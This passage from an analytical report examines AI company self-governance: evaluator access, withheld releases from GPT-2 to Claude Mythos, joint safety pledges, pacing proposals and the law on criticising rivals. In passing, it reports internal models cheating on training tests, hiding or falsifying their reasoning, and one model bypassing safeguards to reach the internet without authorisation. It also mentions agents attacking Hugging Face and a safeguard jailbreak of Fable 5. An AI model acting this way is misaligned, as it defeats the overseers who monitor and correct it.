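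Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for starting voluntarily but has not kept Altman's promise.

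*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. METR reports raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, but the money gives it no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic's work with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raises a concern about financial independence. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, yet it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

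Companies' power to redact is a serious weakness, but evaluators can limit the damage by describing the redactions. After seeing the full version of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) publicly assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier METR post, METR (2025) disclosed that its conclusions had not changed and that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know that an outside evaluator has seen it.

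### A rival's flag or an evaluator's report?

Rivals and embedded evaluators have opposite biases. A rival gains if its competitor looks careless, while an embedded evaluator may lose access if it offends the company. Praise from a rival and criticism from an embedded evaluator therefore deserve extra weight. By that standard, Anthropic's finding that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 is more credible than its complaints about GPT-4o, and METR's correction of Anthropic's "factor of 2" is more credible than METR's reassurances.

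The rival employs far more people who know how frontier models behave than independent evaluators do, and it can speak sooner. Barak and Marks criticised Grok 4 within days of its launch, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo plans to spend four months at OpenAI. An assessment that takes this long may arrive after the company has replaced the model, or after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. A quick complaint from a rival is enough when the problem is a missing system card.

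An evaluator is much better placed to settle a charge about what happened inside the company, such as whether it skipped a test or ignored the result. Marks raised questions of this kind about xAI's tests. A rival can ask them in public, but an evaluator with access to the records could answer them without revealing the company's secrets to its competitors. But evaluators need the company's permission to see those records, and a company with a lot to hide has less reason to give it.

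## Releases held back: how long restraint lasted and what rivals did

Critics and evaluators can press a company to hold back a model, but a few companies have held models back on their own initiative. OpenAI withheld the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, Google kept its chatbots from the public until ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Holding a model back keeps its capabilities from the public only until the company releases it or someone else releases a comparable one.

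### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a model that could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, impersonations, abuse and spam, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

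OpenAI released a medium version of GPT-2 in May 2019, a larger one in August and the full model in November. It sold no products at the time, so the delay cost it little revenue.

For about six months, other developers mostly followed OpenAI's example. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back larger models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy announced that he would publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. OpenAI found such conversations awkward because they touched on secret systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

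Days after OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Several other groups had kept their copies private, but one group's decision to publish was enough to make such a model public, an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI still waited more than two months to release its own full model so that it could complete its trial of staged release, though it acknowledged that even larger models had come out since August.

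OpenAI looked for misuse during the delay by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The few who made explicit plans seemed to lack the skill to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning itself may have drawn attention to the danger. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe.

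OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. Its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10, and the medium, large and full versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI saw the small increase from the large version to the full one as a reason to release the full model. This marginal-risk argument used the company's own previous release as the baseline.

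According to CSET, many machine learning researchers suspected that OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model was a publicity stunt, while policy specialists mostly approved. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but not academics, and had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with the responsible disclosure of software flaws, arguing that no vendor could patch the public's readiness to believe fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

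OpenAI's nine months of follow-up work are hard to explain as just a stunt. But anyone could download the students' copy from August, and the lack of visible misuse after that suggests the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared. The last two months of waiting probably prevented very little misuse.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had capable chatbots well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In January 2020 it described one called Meena but offered no public demonstration, citing problems with safety and bias. In May 2021 it announced a successor, LaMDA, and kept that inside the company too. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two leading researchers who had pushed for a launch, left in 2021 because of this caution and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

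Google kept access to LaMDA restricted when the first competing chatbots appeared. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its service a month later. In August, Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA, but only in a few tightly controlled exercises.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and gained a million users in five days. CNBC reported in December that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could damage its reputation. By January, according to The New York Times, Google was planning a "green lane" to speed up its ethics reviews and was reconsidering how much risk to accept.

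Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the US and UK on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Bloomberg reported in April that Google's reviewers had judged that Bard was not ready and that the head of their team had overruled them. She replied that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

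This is the best evidence among these cases that a rival's launch can end a company's caution, since Google changed its timetable and review process within weeks. ChatGPT's popularity seems to have mattered more than the existence of a public chatbot, because Google had ignored BlenderBot 3. But Google also held back to protect its reputation and its very profitable search engine, so only part of the delay counts as restraint for safety.

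### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier.

Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the programme, according to its *Project Glasswing*. The company also gave up any revenue from selling the model more widely.

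EFF's main objection to the GPT-2 delay did not apply this time, because software flaws have vendors who can fix them and several of the largest vendors were in the programme. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But the suspicion of hype returned. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" because the public could not evaluate it.

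Some outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model outperformed earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence it could find and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure skill at building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people who had called the two models equal had been looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

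Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but they may have spent much more on looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that if everyone had these capabilities, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic therefore had a good reason for caution, even if some of its claims about finding flaws remain unproven.

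### A release with safeguards, and a forced withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations, but different safeguards. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that checked for risky requests, passed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the classifiers.

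In April Anthropic had said it hoped to release such capabilities once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

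Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch also came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Both the planned share sale and this confidence may have played a part. Anthropic relaxed its restraint but continued to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public.

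Anthropic does not seem to have ended its restraint because rivals caught up. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.5 was still well behind at building exploits two days after Fable 5 came out. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level around August, four months after the announcement, but this is a rough guess because the confidence intervals are wide. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely in July, after a preview that the government had required, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Epoch AI's review came too early to include them.

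On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both from everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and also develops its own, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

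Anthropic defended itself with another argument from marginal risk. It found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws, and that even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered with harmless programming more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

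The complaints about xAI and DeepSeek had not led either company to withdraw a model. In this case, a government acted on another developer's finding, and a model was off the market for 19 days as a result. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the flaw was fairly minor, which shows how much harm a false or exaggerated alarm could do once officials can stop a release.

### Models that stay inside the company

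By November 2026 some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' newest internal models could ever be released safely. The people who spoke to Mills were worried because more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used to train them, sometimes by getting round safety limits. They were also worried because researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

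Responding to these concerns, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also objected that a model can be dangerous without being released, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

A company can also benefit from a model it keeps to itself. Some people want AI companies to keep their best models internal and sell products based on them for science and business. That would keep the models away from criminals, but the companies could still earn money from them, and rivals would have little reason to slow down in return.

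The report of these doubts met the same suspicion as the GPT-2 and Mythos announcements. Liu (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* ("Models too powerful to release?"), notes that some people saw it as self-congratulatory marketing, and suggests that companies would win more trust by disclosing how they assess risks than by repeating warnings. But employees who accuse their own executives of neglecting safety seem unlikely to be promoting the company. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't test the models these employees describe.

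Meanwhile, the companies kept launching models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it paused the general release of new advanced models. Frequent releases aren't necessarily careless, and the employees were worried about models more powerful than those on sale. But a company has more to lose by waiting when its rivals release models often. At its pace that autumn, Google would release about 22 models during a nine-month delay like GPT-2's.

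### How much time restraint buys

| Model held back | Start of the delay | Comparable public model from someone else | The company's own general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | The Brown students' copy, after 6 months | After 9 months |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, after 18 months | Bard, after 22 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None by 11 June on Epoch AI's figures | Fable 5, with safeguards, after 2 months |
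| Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | None by 5 December 2026 |

One company's restraint therefore kept a capability from the general public for at most six months with GPT-2, 18 months with Google's chatbots and two months with Mythos. Anthropic's pause began on 30 November, so on 5 December it was too early to tell whether rivals would follow its example or take its customers.

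The length of a delay may matter less than what people do during it. Project Glasswing's partners had the definite task of repairing flaws, and they could make useful progress in nine weeks because each repair left attackers one fewer flaw to use. OpenAI spent much of its nine months trying to detect machine-written text. It built a detector that was about 95% accurate, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Google's delay was the longest, yet schools and newspapers were still unprepared for chatbots when ChatGPT arrived because hardly anyone outside Google had been able to try LaMDA.

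Like the well-known flags, these cases aren't a random sample, so they can't prove how long restraint usually lasts. If a company quietly abandoned a dangerous model and no competitor built one like it, its restraint would be the most successful of all, but outsiders wouldn't know about it. The well-known cases also leave out companies that never considered waiting.

No one can observe when rivals would have released their models if the first company had not held back. OpenAI's decision persuaded some developers to withhold their own models, but it also gave the Brown students a reason to publish theirs. Whether a rival's model is "comparable" is also partly a matter of opinion. If BlenderBot 3 counts as comparable to LaMDA, Google's figure falls from 18 months to 15.

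Some of the delay may have been due to cost and limited computing capacity rather than caution. Users paid $125 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Mythos Preview, compared with $50 for Fable 5, so Mythos Preview may have been too expensive to run for the general public. Even in June, Anthropic planned to limit subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it was unsure whether it had the computing capacity to meet demand.

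## Joint pledges: what AI companies agreed and whether they kept to it

A company that holds back a model on its own has to guess what its rivals will do. A joint pledge should reduce that guesswork. Frontier developers have made three large ones to governments, in 2023, 2024 and 2026, but none sets a penalty for a company that breaks it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people look for weaknesses in their models by attacking them before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, to let outsiders report flaws, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits.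 The other three commitments concerned labels for AI-generated content, research on social risks, and the use of AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

Most of the pledge committed companies to take certain steps without specifying what those steps had to achieve. For example, a signatory had to test a model before releasing it, but the text didn't say which results should stop the release. The pledge also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023.

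The promise to share information led Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to found the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. But the members did not sign an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities until March 2025, 20 months after the founding. Because they share this information confidentially, outsiders know little about how fully each member takes part.

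*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies with a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, counting only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

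A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded, because the rubric gave no credit for secret measures and companies have good reason to keep their security secret. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a way others can verify. Until they do, a rival who suspects a company of breaking its commitment can't tell whether it did or is only keeping its measures secret.

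### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 went further. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. On paper, this is probably the strongest promise of restraint that competing AI companies have made together.

Each company sets its own thresholds, and may take safeguards and the circumstances of a release into account. That leaves room for competitor clauses. A company that goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway seems to break the spirit of the Seoul promise, but might not break its text. Signatories may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

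The original signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in Paris. By METR's count, eight of the twenty companies that had made the promise had not published one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the other twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

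Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The second gap is central to the Seoul promise, because a company that hasn't set a threshold for stopping can hardly break its promise to stop there. The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a company with a poor framework might still behave well.

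A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to enforce the commitments through complaints. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing the model without promptly publishing detailed information about its safety tests. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing this information, and no body was responsible for deciding whether Google had complied.

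### Three steps towards a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, the debate had shifted from releasing models to developing them. On 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff at frontier developers called for tools to slow automated AI development in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The statement did not bind any company, and a company could support building the tools without agreeing to use them.

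OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules in September. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, and evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment.

Two days after that report, on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

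His plan has three steps, and only the first bound anyone:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic committed itself to admitting them. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
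- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the plan the same day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented. Endorsing the plan did not commit anyone to carrying it out.

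Two days later, Altman wrote more specifically that older safety policies had dealt mainly with the release of finished models, and that OpenAI now also prepared "explicit safety cases" before certain training runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI writes one when it expects a run to "significantly increase capability", so it decides for itself which runs need one.

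### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September six AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but it is not legally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord calls for each signatory to protect its frontier models with four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord also leaves room for later federal legislation. The layers are a sensible way to run a hazardous business. If an engineer ignores a control, internal monitoring may catch it, and if that fails, an independent audit may. The board can then overrule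 managers who still want to launch.

Auditors who only confirmed that an AI company had controls might achieve as little as the Responsible Care auditors did. Audits would be far more useful if the auditors could test the models and publish the results.

The Accord partly covers Amodei's first step but not his second, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits of this kind reduce the danger but leave each company just as eager to finish first.

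Each of the four layers also operates within a single company. Google, for example, has no way under them to report that Meta has skipped an audit, and nobody is assigned to investigate. A signatory that suspected another of a breach would have to use the channels that existed before the pledge. Because there is no official penalty, public complaint might be the only sanction available.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Newsweek objected that AI can't conceive of morality and that few people associate morality with corporate boardrooms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The Accord is supposed to bind executives, not their models, so the point about AI doesn't apply. The point about boardrooms is stronger, because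 although executives may well feel bound by a promise made in public beside the president, they also answer to shareholders, and the Accord doesn't change what shareholders want.

### Five principles and a list of experiments

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes what a law should contain and lists what Anthropic is already doing. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table gives Parekh's summary of the five principles, with the closest voluntary step beside each.

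| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular risk reports under its own policy |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | A pause in general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve |
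| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Access for METR since October |
| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

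The speed limit, the newest idea, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same for their successors. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Its researchers can still use the new model for safety and security work, and they can presumably keep using older models for everything.

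Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the work from November to January at the earliest, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

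Anthropic calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can drop any of them without breaking a promise. It also judges for itself which models advance the frontier and when its classifiers are good enough, although METR's staff may be able to check whether it observes the 14 days.

Whether the steps count as restraint depends on how much the companies give up. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have hoped that safer models would sell better or that rivals would slow down too. The pause in releases could become the most expensive step if it lasts, because it keeps new products from customers.

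The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now puts the proposed speed at 85, and wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waits would then total 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted in September. Even the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add only 12 to 18 months over six generations, and less in practice, because work with older models would continue.

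Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices. He admits that leading the field makes this work better but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify that acceleration, and that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

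### What the other signatories have done

OpenAI has done the most after Anthropic. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz. OpenAI was responding to a failure, whereas Anthropic describes its own delay as a precaution. The Accord had little to do with OpenAI's decision, since the companies signed it only at the very end of the month. In November OpenAI gave its four outside assessors less access than Altman had promised.

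OpenAI has also proposed limits for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offer a starting point for shared safety standards. A week earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better prediction.

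A shared measure such as perplexity would help companies hold each other to an agreement, much as reports of toxic emissions let researchers check the chemical industry. But perplexity tracks capability, not danger, and scores are comparable only if every company tests on the same text. Companies also can't measure it on a model that a rival keeps internal, so someone with inside access would have to confirm the figure. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with the idea in his second essay, which suggests that the two companies might agree on a measure before they agree on a limit.

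Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in safety work and in planning a standards body. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced a training delay of its own. Google's rapid releases that autumn, after Hassabis had endorsed pacing, don't look like a slowdown. But they didn't breach the Accord, which doesn't limit how often a company can release a model. A company could in principle release many models while its best one improved slowly.

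### Why wait for the government?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If their leaders really believe development is too fast, no law forces them to continue at this speed.

The companies have partly conceded the point. Altman wrote in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic's November list is also an answer to Sacks, because Anthropic took every step on it alone.

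But the same list shows how far a company will go alone. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait for itself and wants a 60-to-90-day wait for everyone. A company that sincerely wanted a slower race but feared losing it would do the same, though critics can call it hypocrisy. Sacks's challenge is strongest against companies that have endorsed pacing but made no sacrifice of their own. It is weaker as an argument against a law, because a company that slows down can't make the others do the same.

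### Who gains from the rules?

Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. In this view, large companies ask for expensive rules because they can afford to comply and smaller ones can't. Anthropic replied that it had supported California's SB 53, which spares smaller companies its heaviest duties.

Amodei's new proposal lends the critics some support. Licensed testers with the power to block a training run could delay a newcomer just as it was catching up with the leaders. He again recommends export controls and embedded evaluators, which would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

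Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes letting compliance protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic would face both the extra rules and the lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would probably ask for one weak federal law that overrode the states and protected anyone who complied. The proposal also spares most start-ups because it covers only frontier companies. The details of a bill would matter more than anyone's motives, particularly who licenses the testers and how quickly they must decide.

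### Chinese developers have promised nothing

The Accord loosely binds American companies but no Chinese ones, so critics argue that pacing would let China take the lead. Amodei shares part of this worry and rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

He replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them. He also welcomes a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't commit China to slowing down.

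Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In February 2025 he had imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, but six months would now use up at least half of the lead, and possibly all. If every American company delayed by six weeks, that would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead, unless export controls also slowed the Chinese companies.

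A delay by Anthropic alone slows the United States much less than a joint delay would, because OpenAI and Google can carry on. The objection that slowing down helps China is therefore strongest against the common rules that would protect a careful company from its American rivals. It is weaker against audits and embedded evaluators, which need not slow companies much.

A pledge among American companies also can't keep a capability from the public indefinitely. If all six signatories held back a dangerous model, a Chinese developer might publish the weights of a similar one 6 to 12 months later. That delay would still be longer than the time Project Glasswing's partners had to repair software before Fable 5 came out.

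## Legal analysis: what companies may say about rivals and agree with them

If the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed among themselves to delay a dangerous model, their customers could sue them. A signatory that publicly criticised another's model would run much less legal risk, as long as it got its facts right. American and European law have separate rules for speaking about a rival, exchanging information with it, and agreeing with it to hold back.

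### Speaking about a rival

An American company can answer a competitor's criticism with three main legal claims.

Defamation law protects a company's reputation. A company that sues for defamation must show that the speaker made a false statement of fact about it to others and was at fault. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. Courts would probably treat a frontier developer as a public figure in a dispute over its own models.

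Trade libel covers false statements about a product. The company suing usually has to prove malice too, along with a specific financial loss such as a cancelled contract. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found that the sound only moved along the wall between the speakers, but Bose lost in the Supreme Court in 1984 because it had not proved malice.

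A company that criticizes a rival faces the most legal danger from a false advertising claim, because the rival doesn't have to prove malice. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a company sue over a false or misleading statement of fact about its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company must show that the statement was likely to influence customers and hurt its business. A court can then stop the campaign and award up to three times the damages. Boaz Barak's personal post about Grok 4 probably wouldn't count as advertising, but an OpenAI sales presentation with the same points might.

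Companies need to be particularly careful when citing their own tests, because if an advertiser claims that tests prove something, a competitor can win by showing that they don't. For example, if OpenAI had advertised its raw jailbreak scores as proof that Claude was weaker, Anthropic could have pointed to the grading errors.

In a 2013 case between two makers of drugs for premature babies' lungs, a federal appeals court in New York held that a company is not liable for its conclusions on a question scientists still debate if it describes its data and methods accurately. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling, but it is a good reason to publish the method along with the score.

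California lets people ask for early dismissal when they are sued for speaking on a public issue, but it excludes many statements that companies make about competitors' products to promote their own. A watchdog such as AI Lab Watch may therefore be better protected than OpenAI for making the same statement.

European Union rules on comparative advertising are stricter in some ways. An advertiser that identifies a competitor must compare relevant features that people can verify, and must not mislead them or denigrate the competitor. A true criticism in contemptuous language could still be unlawful. Courts can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims, and an advertiser that leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where to find them. Dario Amodei's interview about DeepSeek may not have been advertising, but an advertisement that relied on the same secret test would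 be hard to defend.

### Wording a flag

Here are two invented statements about a company called X:

- **Risky:** "X never tested its new model and knows it will help terrorists."
- **Safer:** "X's framework promises a system card at launch, but we found none on its website at noon on 10 July, and we think X should have waited."

A competitor normally can't know what X tested or what its managers believe, so making the first statement risks a lawsuit the speaker might lose. Samuel Marks took a smaller risk of this kind when he wrote that xAI did not assess safety before launch.

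Anyone can check both facts in the second statement, and the rest is an opinion about them. American law generally protects an opinion if the speaker discloses the facts behind it and gets them right. Adding "in our opinion" to an accusation doesn't help if listeners would assume the speaker has undisclosed evidence for it.

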